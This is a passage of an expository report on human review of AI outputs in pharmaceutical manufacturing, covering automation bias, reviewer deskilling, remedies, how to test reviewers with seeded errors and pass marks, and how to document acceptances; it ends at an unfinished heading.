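People who see a proposed answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. Someone reading the torn-glove report without a proposed class has to ask what a tear could do to the product. If the screen already shows "minor", it is easier to ask whether "minor" seems reasonable, which it does for a short report about a replaced glove.

Small differences in effort can strengthen this tendency. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants accepted more wrong figures than the others but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many GxP systems have a similar imbalance, because accepting an output takes one click while overriding it requires a written justification. In a plant where missed critical deviations do the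 most harm, this imbalance encourages reviewers to make the more harmful mistake.

Participants who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors than sceptical ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three outputs all right or all wrong. The last result conflicts with research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Ten short tasks may be too few to build the trust that develops over months at work.

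The rarity of AI errors is probably a bigger problem in a plant than in any of these experiments. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Researchers who test reviewers add errors so that they have enough to measure. The model that Tsai and colleagues used was 98.46 percent accurate, so it made about 1.5 errors in 100 checks, but they raised that to 21 in 100 for the experiment. In the mammogram study, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong.

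If the imagined plant has three critical deviations a year and the model wrongly rates 5 percent of them as minor, a reviewer who sees every report will meet such an error about once in seven years. Reviewers can't stay practised at catching errors this rare, and the hundreds of correct outputs in between give them good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. Tsai and colleagues describe competing theories of why attention declines during long monitoring tasks, including that the work exhausts people's capacity to process information and that its monotony makes them mindless. A firm that reduces the workload may therefore relieve the exhaustion but make the monotony worse.

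Reviewers who expect one kind of error can also miss another. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83 percent of the radiologists did not notice it. A reviewer who has learned that a model confuses "minor" and "major" may similarly fail to notice that it has assigned a report to the wrong product.

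Time pressure gives reviewers less chance to catch errors, but there is little direct evidence from AI review. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes senior radiologists who check more than 100 reports a day and may miss up to 10 percent of subtle errors with serious consequences. Those figures do not show whether they would miss fewer with a lighter workload. Beck and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences between participants, those who took longer over the whole task were more accurate. But participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively. Extra time probably helps only if people use it to check the source.

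Fluent text can also read well with something missing. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. However, people make some of the same omissions as the model. In the study of discharge notes, the AI drafts left out six items, and physicians writing by hand had omitted the same items in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that many were unimportant. A fair test of omissions therefore needs a list, made in advance, of the facts that a document must contain.

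### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at judging cases unaided because the model usually does it for them. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI highlights possible growths on a live video of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced such a system and 22.4 percent afterwards. The comparison was observational, so changes in patients or working conditions could account for some of the fall.

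A later trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

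The Norwegian trial makes a large and universal loss of skill less likely, but it was too small to exclude a moderate one. For experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing access to the AI.

A deviation reviewer might be more at risk of losing skill than an endoscopist. The endoscopist still steers the instrument and inspects the whole bowel, so much of the skill stays in use. A reviewer who only sees reports with a proposed class may stop practising classification altogether, and a new reviewer may never learn it. Nobody seems to have tested this in GxP work. A plant could reduce the risk by regularly giving reviewers reports without a proposed class.

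### Which remedies work?

General training in AI is not enough to keep wrong outputs from misleading qualified people. The physicians in the 2025 trial had all taken a 20-hour AI course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

There is better evidence that knowledge of the task itself helps people catch wrong outputs. The most experienced mammogram readers resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at the higher training level had about a tenth of the odds of being misled, though the paper calls for larger studies to confirm so strong an effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from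 the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on an identification task less often than members of the public. This is weaker evidence because the two groups differ in many ways besides training. None of these studies suggests that expertise removes the problem.

AI explanations have a mixed record of improving clinicians' accuracy. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. Accuracy was 63.9 percent when the model also gave explanations, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer.

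That result does not show that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When the model was wrong, they still gave its diagnosis in about 30 percent of cases, about as often as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75. When the researchers compared only cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

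*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these findings. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the task alone. For the torn glove, a fluent paragraph on why the event is minor would probably increase over-reliance. A display showing that the model relied on "replaced" and "restarted" and gave no weight to "tear" would let the reviewer see the mistake in seconds.

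Some experimental evidence supports confidence scores that carry independent information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 trial with a study of 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained serious errors. The treatment group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

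The trial cannot separate the effects of the two parts, but the traffic light is more interesting for a plant because it did not depend on the confidence of the model that had made the mistake. In the pharmacists' experiment, displaying uncertainty made them spend longer looking at the original pictures, which is useful only if they were checking the pictures rather than trying to understand the display.

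Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI output is the most direct remedy for anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance. People can still benefit from the model when they do this. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that an organisation can count how often the AI turned a correct judgement into a wrong one.

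The drawback is that the reviewer repeats the whole job, which removes most of the time saved. This is practical for a three-way classification, especially if the plant limits it to sterile operations or a random sample, but not for a twenty-page procedure. For a procedure that long, the reviewer could instead list the essential steps and limits before opening the draft, then look for each one. This should help with omissions in particular, but that expectation is extrapolated from experiments on simpler tasks.

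### A GMP pilot with higher agreement

Amin's pilot is the closest published evidence on the imagined plant's task. It used a prototype AI module on a commercial platform for validation documents. In one of its two projects, the model classified deviations, proposing "minor", "major" or "critical" for each of 120 anonymised records from past validation reports. Experts accepted, modified or rejected each proposal using a "rationale card" that listed the features behind it.

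Amin measured the experts' agreement with a consensus of quality assurance staff. Without AI, they matched the consensus on 82 percent of records, and with it on 90 percent. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if both sides assigned classes at random, each with its usual frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement of 82 percent and a kappa of 0.71 imply that pₑ was about 0.38. With the same pₑ, 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.84. The rises in kappa and accuracy therefore reflect nearly the same finding, which is about ten more matching records out of 120.

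Reviewers who see the same AI suggestions can agree more often yet miss more errors. Suppose two people independently classify 100 deviations, ten of them critical. Each underrates a different four of the critical ones, so they disagree on eight deviations. A model then classifies all 100 and labels the ten critical ones "minor", and both people accept every class it proposes. They now agree on all 100 and kappa reaches 1, but each misses ten critical deviations instead of four. Beck and colleagues warn that in data labelling, agreement may overstate quality if everyone has seen the same suggestions.

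Comparison with an expert consensus avoids this only if the consensus is right and independent of the model. Amin does not say whether the quality staff had seen the model's proposed classes. Even if they had not, if a company has always underrated torn gloves, its model, reviewers and expert consensus may all make the same mistake. Seeded errors whose correct class was established by outside evidence would have tested for this, but the pilot had none.

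The pilot suggests that expert review removed, on balance, about six of every 16 errors made by the model. The model alone had a kappa of 0.74. If chance agreement was again 0.38, it matched the consensus on about 84 percent of records, compared with 90 percent after review. This estimate is rough because the model alone was tested on only 30 deviation records.

Amin also hid parts of the display to measure their effect. Without the rationale cards, experts' acceptance rate for AI proposals fell by 11 percentage points. Without the confidence ranges, their override rate rose by 7 points. Amin takes this as support for both features, but there is no evidence that the additional proposals experts accepted because of them were correct. A persuasive card attached to a wrong class would also raise acceptance.

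### From hospitals to GxP

The direction of these findings probably applies to GxP reviewers. Anchoring has appeared in several professions and with advice from both people and machines, and a deviation reviewer, like a mammogram reader, sees the evidence together with a proposed category. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with sonographers either, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* openly extrapolates from other kinds of imaging.

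The percentages are much less transferable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Some features of GxP work should help reviewers. Their names stay on the decision for years, and they can often reopen the original record, ask the operator what happened or wait until morning to decide. A written procedure can specify when they should do so.

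The work is also harder because errors are rarer than in the experiments, reviewers use the same model for months instead of an hour, and feedback is poor. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy that a rating was wrong, but a deviation closed as minor normally receives no further investigation. Its reviewer may therefore count a missed error as another correct output. A plant that assumes its reviewers will catch 80 percent of wrong classifications has no published study to support that figure and would have to test it with its own staff and reports.

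## What must a reviewer know, and how can it be tested?

A plant has to decide what its reviewers should be able to do before it can test them. Reviewers need to understand the process and the product, know where the model tends to fail, judge a case from the source data without the model's output, and recognise when to pass a case to someone else. They also need authority, time and independence, which training can't provide.

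### Four abilities

Reviewing the torn-glove report requires all four abilities. A reviewer who knows how sterile filling works will see that a new glove protects only the vials filled after the change. The vials filled before it are the problem, and the report omits their number, which a reviewer with only general knowledge of AI would not think to ask for.

To judge which of forty reports to distrust most, the reviewer needs to know both the process and that the model was trained on many reports of routine repairs and few of breached barriers. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would have the firm divide the model's inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by site, equipment or severity of defect. A plant that breaks down its acceptance test results by subgroup can give its reviewers a list of the model's weak points, though the draft does not call for this. Reviewers should also look for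 errors that are not on the list, since people who expect one kind of error can overlook another.

The third ability is judging the case without the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. The person may miss a cue because the interface presents it badly or too briefly, or because they lack attention, motivation or training. Some cues about the glove are in the report, but others are in the filling line's logs. A reviewer who cannot open the logs, or has never learned to read them, can check the class only against the operator's account.

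If the report and the log disagree, a fact is missing, or the model was never meant to classify that kind of event, the reviewer should escalate the case instead of choosing the most plausible class. They need to know whom to call, including at night.

### ISPE's three competences

Stockton and colleagues, in ISPE's magazine, name three key competences for working with AI in GxP. The first is critical thinking, which they define, using a passage from GAMP 5, ISPE's general guide to computerised systems, as informed judgement about where and how far to apply quality and compliance activities, rather than following the same checklist for every part of a system. The second is AI literacy, which covers how AI methods work, how to use them and how they fit their context. The third is data understanding, which covers where data came from and what may be wrong with them.

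AI literacy and data understanding together nearly cover knowledge of where a model fails, if the reviewer learns them for that particular model and its training data. Stockton and colleagues treat process and product knowledge as a requirement for critical thinking. For a deviation reviewer, it should have its own entry, because the experiments on wrong outputs give stronger evidence for task knowledge than for general AI training. ISPE's list has no separate entry for escalation or for reaching a decision without the model.

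The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. ISPE's three competences are meant for a whole organisation, including the people who choose and validate systems. They make a sensible outline for a training programme but are too general to test directly. To test a reviewer's critical thinking, for example, an examiner has to find a case in which critical thinking would change the decision.

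### Authority, time and independence

A course can supply only some of what a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes conditions that the person must meet, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) puts them in plain terms. Overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly.

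To intervene, a reviewer in the imagined plant needs the authority to change a class and to start a hold on the batch. Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, recommend access controls that let only people with the necessary expertise validate or override outputs. These controls do little for a qualified reviewer whose manager demands an explanation for every override but never for an acceptance.

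Time is easier to specify, and people who inspect filled vials by eye already work to explicit limits. In *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an industry guide from the ECA Foundation, Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025) allow about ten seconds per container, half against a white background and half against a black one. They aim for 30 minutes of inspection followed by a break of at least five minutes, for no more than four hours in total. A plant could derive a similar limit for deviation review from its own tests. If reviewers who pass those tests need four minutes per report, forty reports take two hours and forty minutes, so a reviewer with one hour left should hand some of them over.

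Independence means that the reviewer has nothing to gain from accepting. Production staff want the batch released, and the model's owner may want a low override rate, so the reviewer should not report to either. Vial inspection has a similar safeguard. After operators inspect a whole batch, the quality unit inspects a sample of the vials they passed. Le, Mastenbaum and colleagues (2025) advise in *Visual Inspection Is Key to Ensuring Patient Safety* that neither the person who made the units nor the person who first inspected them should inspect this sample.

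### A profile for the deviation reviewer

For the imagined plant, these requirements could produce the following profile.

| Requirement | What it means for the deviation reviewer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process and product | Can explain how gloves, filters and air pressure protect open vials, and what could happen if each failed | Supervised time on the filling line; correct classes, with reasons, for reports shown without a proposed class |
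| Model | Knows which sites and years the training reports came from, which events the model underrates and what its confidence score means | Picks out reports that lie outside the intended use or resemble known errors |
| Source data | Checks the report against the line's logs before adopting a class | Detection rate on seeded errors, including errors visible only in the logs |
| Escalation | Knows which cases to pass on, and to whom | Test cases in which escalation is the only right answer |
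| Authority | Can change a class and start a batch hold without consent from production or the model's owner | Job description and system access rights |
| Time | Gets no more reports per shift than the pace of the test allows | Workload compared with times recorded in the test |
| Independence | Has no targets for closing deviations or agreeing with the model | Reporting lines and performance targets |

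The Qualified Person who certifies the batch needs different skills from the reviewers because they will not reread most of the reports and must judge whether the reviewers' work is good enough to rely on. They should know that a model was involved, what its intended use is, and when the plant last changed it. They should also read a reviewer's test result critically and notice, for instance, that a score of 90 percent rests on ten cases or that every missed case concerned sterility. They still need enough process knowledge to see that classifying a torn glove as "minor" is questionable and to reopen the case.

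The plant could test this by giving the Qualified Person several batch records, the reviewers' latest results and a note that the model changed last month, then asking which batches they would certify and what they would want to know before deciding.

### Why a course certificate is not enough

Firms usually use attendance records to prove that staff have had legally required training, but these records show what someone was taught, not whether they can find an error. The physicians in the 2025 trial had taken an AI course, but flawed advice still misled them.

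In other inspection work, the gap between certification and performance can be large. In non-destructive examination, technicians look for hidden flaws in equipment without damaging it. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, reports that when experienced, certified technicians first attempt a test that simulates field work, the pass rate is rarely above 50 percent. Some of the flawed test pieces came from equipment that had been in service, so artificial flaws probably don't explain the low rate.

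*Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* describes radiographers who completed a six-month training programme in reading mammograms. In a test afterwards, their median detection rate for cancer was 73.3 percent, and they wrongly flagged 49.5 percent of the healthy cases. A certificate of completion would not have shown these results. The test set was deliberately difficult, and US radiologists wrongly flagged 38.9 percent of its healthy cases.

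### How plants qualify visual inspectors

Medicine manufacturers already test visual inspectors on their ability to find rare errors. These inspectors check filled containers for cracks, particles and other defects. USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, describes inspection as "a probabilistic process", because even a good inspector will sometimes miss a visible particle. *USP monograph 〈1790〉 "Visual Inspection of Injections" comes into force* notes that the chapter is explanatory rather than mandatory.

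Inspectors miss some particles far more often than others. Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection*, cite studies in which inspectors looked for test particles of known size. The probability of detection was below 5 percent for particles smaller than 50 micrometres, about 70 percent for those between 50 and 100, and above 95 percent for most particles larger than 200. Narhi and colleagues propose certifying inspectors by the percentage of each type of particle they detect.

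Under PIC/S's *Annex 1 Manufacture of sterile medicinal products* (2023), which follows the EU text, a manufacturer should keep a library of all known classes of defect and use it for training. The samples for the inspectors' annual test come from this library, and the test should allow for worst cases such as fatigue or a fast conveyor.

FDA draft guidance from 2021 describes the test in more detail. Quality assurance staff prepare and approve a mixture of good and defective units. Trained inspectors confirm beforehand that the defects can be detected under normal conditions. No marking on the units shows which are defective, and the quality unit controls the set so that nobody can manipulate the result. Defective units typically make up no more than 10 to 20 percent of the set, partly because people who expect many defects reject more good units. A protocol sets the duration, grading, pass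 marks, consequences of failure and how often inspectors must requalify, all in advance.

Posset and colleagues describe how a new inspector usually qualifies. The trainee practises on a training kit, then inspects real units while an experienced colleague reinspects every one. To qualify, the trainee must find all the critical defects and a set share of the major ones. They may also reject only a limited share of good units, for example 5 to 10 percent, because otherwise an inspector could pass by rejecting everything. The Parenteral Drug Association (PDA, 2024) recommends less than 5 percent.

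*Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products* (Das, 2020) gives an example in which three inspectors each examine the same 100 vials three times, and 20 of the vials are defective. The inspectors are right in 862 of 900 inspections, or 95.8 percent. They accept a defective vial in 5 of 180 inspections and reject a good one in 33 of 720. Overall accuracy is a poor pass mark because most of the vials are good, so someone who accepted every vial would still score 80 percent.

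One good vial in the example caused eight wrong answers out of nine. Das treats it as a borderline case and recommends replacing it. A plant that tests reviewers of AI output should be slower to discard such cases. If nearly every reviewer accepts "minor" for a certain report, the answer key may be wrong, but the model's output may also have exposed an error that the whole team shares.

### Building a test for AI review

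Vial inspection is a useful precedent because inspectors, like people reviewing AI output, have to find rare errors among many acceptable items, and a missed error may go unnoticed. Two differences affect the design of the test. Classifying a deviation is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a vial either contains a glass fragment or does not. Reviewers are also shown the AI's proposed answer, while inspectors judge each vial without one.

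The plant therefore has to establish the right answers carefully. Draft Annex 22's standard for labelling a model's test data also suits a test of reviewers, so several experts should classify each report independently, without seeing the model's output. Physical evidence, such as a leak test on the glove, should count for more than their opinions. If the experts can't agree on a case, the plant can leave it out of the test or count escalation as the right answer.

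The best seeded errors are ones the model has made in acceptance testing or in use, because invented errors tend to be more obvious or stranger than those reviewers will meet. If too few of the model's real errors are dangerous, the plant will have to construct others by attaching a wrong class to a past report. Draft Annex 22 discourages using generative AI to produce test data for models, and a plant should be similarly cautious about using it to create seeded errors.

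The set should contain several kinds of case:

- **Wrong classes in both directions.** Critical events rated as minor should be the most numerous, because they are the most dangerous.
- **Omissions.** The line's log might record a pressure alarm that the operator did not mention. In pharmacovigilance, the equivalent is a side effect in the original report that the model did not extract.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A report from a new packaging line, or one written in an unusual style, tests whether the reviewer recognises that the model is outside its intended use.
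- **Correct outputs that look wrong.** An alarming report about a machine that held no product at the time may really be minor. Such cases reveal reviewers who override whenever a report sounds serious.

Some test reports should appear without a proposed class. Suppose a reviewer classifies 95 percent of critical events correctly without a suggestion, but only 70 percent when the screen shows "minor". This reviewer knows the process but is following the model, so another course on sterile filling would not help. A reviewer who scores 70 percent both ways needs to learn more about the process. For a fair comparison, the plant can split the team in half and show each half the proposed class only on the reports that the other half sees without one. Repeating the unaided part every year would show whether reviewers are losing the ability to classify events on their own.

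The test should match routine work, with the same screen, access to the same logs and the same pace. *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* recommends realistic time limits for inspectors and a test that lasts about as long as they normally work between breaks.

The test should run outside the live system, for example in a separate copy, because an invented deviation in the live system would be a false GMP record. Such a record could put a real batch on hold, distort the plant's trend data or reach the Qualified Person as if it were real. The plant can file the test results with the reviewer's training records. Any reports of real events used in the test should be anonymised copies, and the originals should stay unchanged.

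The quality unit should hold the answer key to the seeded errors. A plant could also borrow draft Annex 22's rules for protecting a model's test data, which include restricted access, a log of changes, no stray copies and a record of which data were used, when and how often. If developers train the next version of the model on the seeded errors, the plant can no longer be sure that those cases represent the mistakes the model makes.

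### How many errors does the test need?

A small test says little about a reviewer's true detection rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded errors. The observed rate is 90 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 percent. The lower limit is the detection rate *p* at which a reviewer would catch 45 or more of the 50 with a probability of only 2.5 percent:

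Σ C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 45 to 50

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.78. The upper limit is the catch rate at which a reviewer would have the same probability of catching 45 or fewer. Das applies this type of interval to vial inspectors and suggests requiring both the observed score and the lower limit to exceed a threshold.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 95 percent of errors, the test must include 59 errors and the reviewer must catch them all. The same calculation gives the 59 critical deviations needed to test the model. The table shows how many errors the test needs if the reviewer is allowed to miss some.

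| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show at least 90% detection | Errors needed to show at least 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Such a test is time-consuming. If one report in ten contains an error, a test with 59 errors needs 590 reports, which take about 39 hours to review at four minutes each. If one in five contains an error, the test takes about 20 hours, but its error rate is even further from that of routine work.

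This standard is also harsh. A reviewer who catches 98 percent of errors has only a 30 percent chance of catching 59 in a row, and one who catches 99 percent has a 55 percent chance. A plant that required every reviewer to meet it would fail many of its best.

A plant could combine the results of several reviewers instead. If five reviewers each caught 45 of 50, the combined rate would still be 90 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 86 to 93 percent. That interval is too narrow if all five saw the same cases, because they may tend to miss the same ones. The combined rate can support a claim about the process as a whole, but each reviewer still needs an individual pass mark because the combined rate can hide one weak reviewer among four strong ones.

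### Setting the pass marks

The plant needs to score detection and false overrides separately. For the most dangerous errors, it could follow the vial inspectors' rule and allow no misses. If the test contained 20 critical events that the model had rated as minor, a reviewer with a true detection rate of 99 percent would have an 82 percent chance of finding them all, compared with about 1 percent for a reviewer with a rate of 80 percent. A reviewer with a rate of 90 percent would pass 12 percent of the time, or 23 percent if allowed a second attempt on different cases. Allowing one retest would therefore pass most excellent reviewers who failed the first time, without letting many weak ones through.

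The plant might allow false overrides on 5 percent of correct outputs, or 10 out of 200. This limit can be more lenient than the one for missed critical events, which do far more harm. The plant still needs a limit, because a reviewer who overrides indiscriminately has not shown that they can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Results for each kind of error matter as much as the total. The reviewer who caught 45 of 50 errors may have caught all 30 wrong classes but only 15 of the 20 omissions, or 75 percent. The plant should also score whether the reviewer chose the right class after rejecting the wrong one. A reviewer who raises the torn glove from "minor" to "major" has noticed the error, but the batch may still not be held.

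A reviewer who fails the test should stop accepting AI outputs on their own until they have retrained and passed on new cases. In Posset and colleagues' guide, an inspector with a second significant inspection failure takes another eye test and repeats the training and qualification. When a reviewer of AI outputs fails, the first step is to find out which requirement was missing. If the reviewer could not open the logs or ran out of time, retraining will not solve the problem.

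A failed test also raises doubts about the reviewer's earlier work. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked its staff to examine statistically whether an ultrasonic inspector's failure to requalify casts doubt on their past inspections. For a deviation reviewer, one failure is weak evidence that the past year's reviews were poor, since a person who catches 95 percent of critical errors still has about a 64 percent chance of missing at least one in a set of 20. But if every miss concerns damaged gloves, the plant has good reason to reread the glove reports that this person accepted.

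### When to test again

Annual requalification is the obvious starting point, since inspectors already follow it. A change to the model is another reason to retest the people who review its output. Clause 10.1 of draft Annex 22 would require a firm to evaluate whether any change to the model, the system or the process requires a new test of the model. The firm should also evaluate whether the reviewers need retesting. A better model may make fewer errors but make them on different reports, so reviewers who have learned the old weak points may look in the wrong place. A short test on the new version's errors will often be enough. New products, changes to the screen and long absences are also good reasons for a short test.

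Reviewers can remember the answers when a test is reused. Vial inspectors have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a deviation report is much easier to remember than a vial. After one test, everyone will know the answer to the torn-glove case. The questions and answers on manual inspection favour a consistent kit, so that a plant can compare results over time, but Le and colleagues recommend rotating units in small kits so that inspectors do not memorise them. For reviewers, the plant could keep several sets of test cases of similar difficulty and record who has seen which cases. It should also keep training and test cases separate.

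### Do people behave differently when tested?

People who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift. Posset and colleagues doubt that an exam for vial inspectors can simulate fatigue when the candidate's job depends on the result, because adrenaline from nervousness counteracts tiredness. They add that proper breaks should prevent fatigue from affecting inspection. Le and colleagues nevertheless think the test should ideally be held at the end of a shift.

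The high share of errors also changes how reviewers behave. According to the study of radiographers, readers tend to recall more women for further examination in test sets than in real screening. Similarly, someone reviewing AI outputs may reject more of them in the test than at work, which would make both the detection rate and the false override rate look higher than they usually are. A plant can reduce this effect by spreading the test over several sessions and varying the share of errors, with none in some sessions, so that reviewers who find one error cannot infer how many more to expect.

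Breast screening offers some evidence that test results relate to real performance. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* compared 41 readers' test results with changes in their cancer detection rates in practice. Readers who caught more cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (correlation 0.69). But those who correctly cleared more healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.53), so part of the link may reflect a greater willingness to recall patients. The study was small and observational. *Successes and challenges in extracting information from DICOM image databases* also finds some evidence of a relationship but cautions that limited test sets do not fully measure performance.

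Where reviewers take the test may matter less. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists read test sets either at workshops or at their own clinics, and overall performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both groups knew they were reading test sets, so the study can't show how much that knowledge changed their behaviour.

A pass shows that a reviewer can catch errors when alert, and the plant should treat the score as an optimistic estimate of how many they catch in routine work. A clear failure is easier to interpret, because a reviewer who repeatedly accepts a "minor" rating for breached barriers while looking for errors will probably do the same with forty reports in the queue.

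## How should an acceptance be documented?

A reviewer at the imagined plant may accept thousands of outputs between annual tests. Someone else examining an acceptance years later will depend on the documents, so these should contain enough to work out what the reviewer saw, what they checked and why they agreed.

The US rule on electronic records, eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), is binding and has changed little since the FDA issued it. The most detailed EU provisions, PIC/S's *Chapter 4* on documentation and *Annex 11* on computerised systems, are still drafts.

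### Three layers of documents

Draft Chapter 4 divides GMP documents into instructions, which set out what people should do, and records, which are evidence of what they did. An acceptance needs two instructions and a record.

The intended use description defines the tasks of the model and the reviewer. At the imagined plant it might read: "The model proposes a class for deviations reported in English from filling lines 1 and 2. A qualified reviewer compares the report with the line's logs and decides the class. No class takes effect before the reviewer signs." The last sentence makes the arrangement human-in-the-loop, which Clinical Leader (2026) defines as requiring a human decision before an output becomes final. Without that sentence, staff could take "human oversight" to mean that someone looks through the results once a week. Draft Annex 22 would require the description to cover the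 reviewer's responsibility only if the firm has reduced its testing of the model, but including it in every case does no harm.

The procedure sets out the steps for meeting that responsibility, and the record shows how a reviewer followed them for one output. Each record should identify the versions of the model and the procedure, and the procedure should identify the intended use description it implements. Suppose the plant discovers in 2029 that version 2.3 of its model underrated the seriousness of torn gloves. Staff can find every decision that involved version 2.3 and check whether the procedure at the time required reviewers to look at the glove's leak tests. Without version numbers, they would have to reread every deviation.

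These links can also prevent misuse. The company in the Pharmaceutical Online column found that its model was underrating deviations at a packaging site. It then required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site whose data was not used to train the model. If the intended use description lists the permitted sites, the software can be set to propose classes only for deviations at those sites.

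### The review procedure

The procedure should first state who may accept an output. Section 11.10 in the eCFR requires checks that allow only authorised people to sign a record. The plant can link the list of authorised reviewers to their test results, so that anyone who fails a test loses signing rights that day. Draft PIC/S Annex 11 would deny administrator rights to people who do GMP work, which would stop reviewers from restoring their own access.

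The procedure should also name the source data that the reviewer must open, because "all relevant data" is too vague to follow or to check. For a torn glove, it could name the operator's report, the glove's leak tests, the line's log since the glove last passed a test, and the list of batches filled in that time. Section 11.10 also calls for system checks that enforce the order of steps where appropriate. The plant can use such a check to block the signature until the reviewer has opened all four records, though it cannot ensure that the reviewer reads them.

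The procedure should also state which events reviewers must classify before the software shows them its proposed class, for example every event on a sterile line and a random sample of the rest. The system should keep the reviewer's first classification even if they later change it. Draft Annex 11 would have systems prompt users for a reason whenever they change a stored value, so a reviewer who changed "critical" to "minor" after seeing the output would have to explain why.

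The procedure should define the grounds for an override. Reviewers should override an output when the source data contradict it or when it does not fit the plant's definitions of the three classes. They should not have to explain how the model went wrong. If the evidence is complete but they still hesitate between two classes, they should choose the more serious one, because an error in that direction does less harm.

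The procedure should list the same grounds for escalation that the plant uses in its reviewer tests, and state who takes escalated cases at any hour and how quickly they must respond. It must also specify what happens to the batch in the meantime. A report queued as "minor, pending" does not stop the batch from moving forward, so the plant should treat an escalated deviation as critical until someone has decided the case.

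If the model returns "undecided", as draft PIC/S Annex 22 suggests for very low confidence scores, the reviewer should classify the event from the source data. The screen should not show the model's best guess, because it could still influence the reviewer. Reviewers should also open the source data when confidence is high, since the model can still be wrong. The draft would have systems log confidence scores during testing, where applicable. The plant should also log them in routine use, so that it can see whether reviewers override low-confidence outputs more often than others.

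Finally, someone has to check the reviewers' decisions. Draft Annex 11's provisions on reviewing audit trails are a useful model. They call for a procedure that specifies who reviews what and when, and for reviewers who are not directly involved in the activity. These reviewers concentrate on the greatest risks, verify the reasons for changes, and normally finish before the batch is released. At the imagined plant, before the Qualified Person certifies the batch, a second member of the quality unit could reread every sterile-line deviation that a colleague accepted as minor. The same person could sort several months of deviation classes by site and equipment to look for errors that no single report would reveal.

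### What the record should contain

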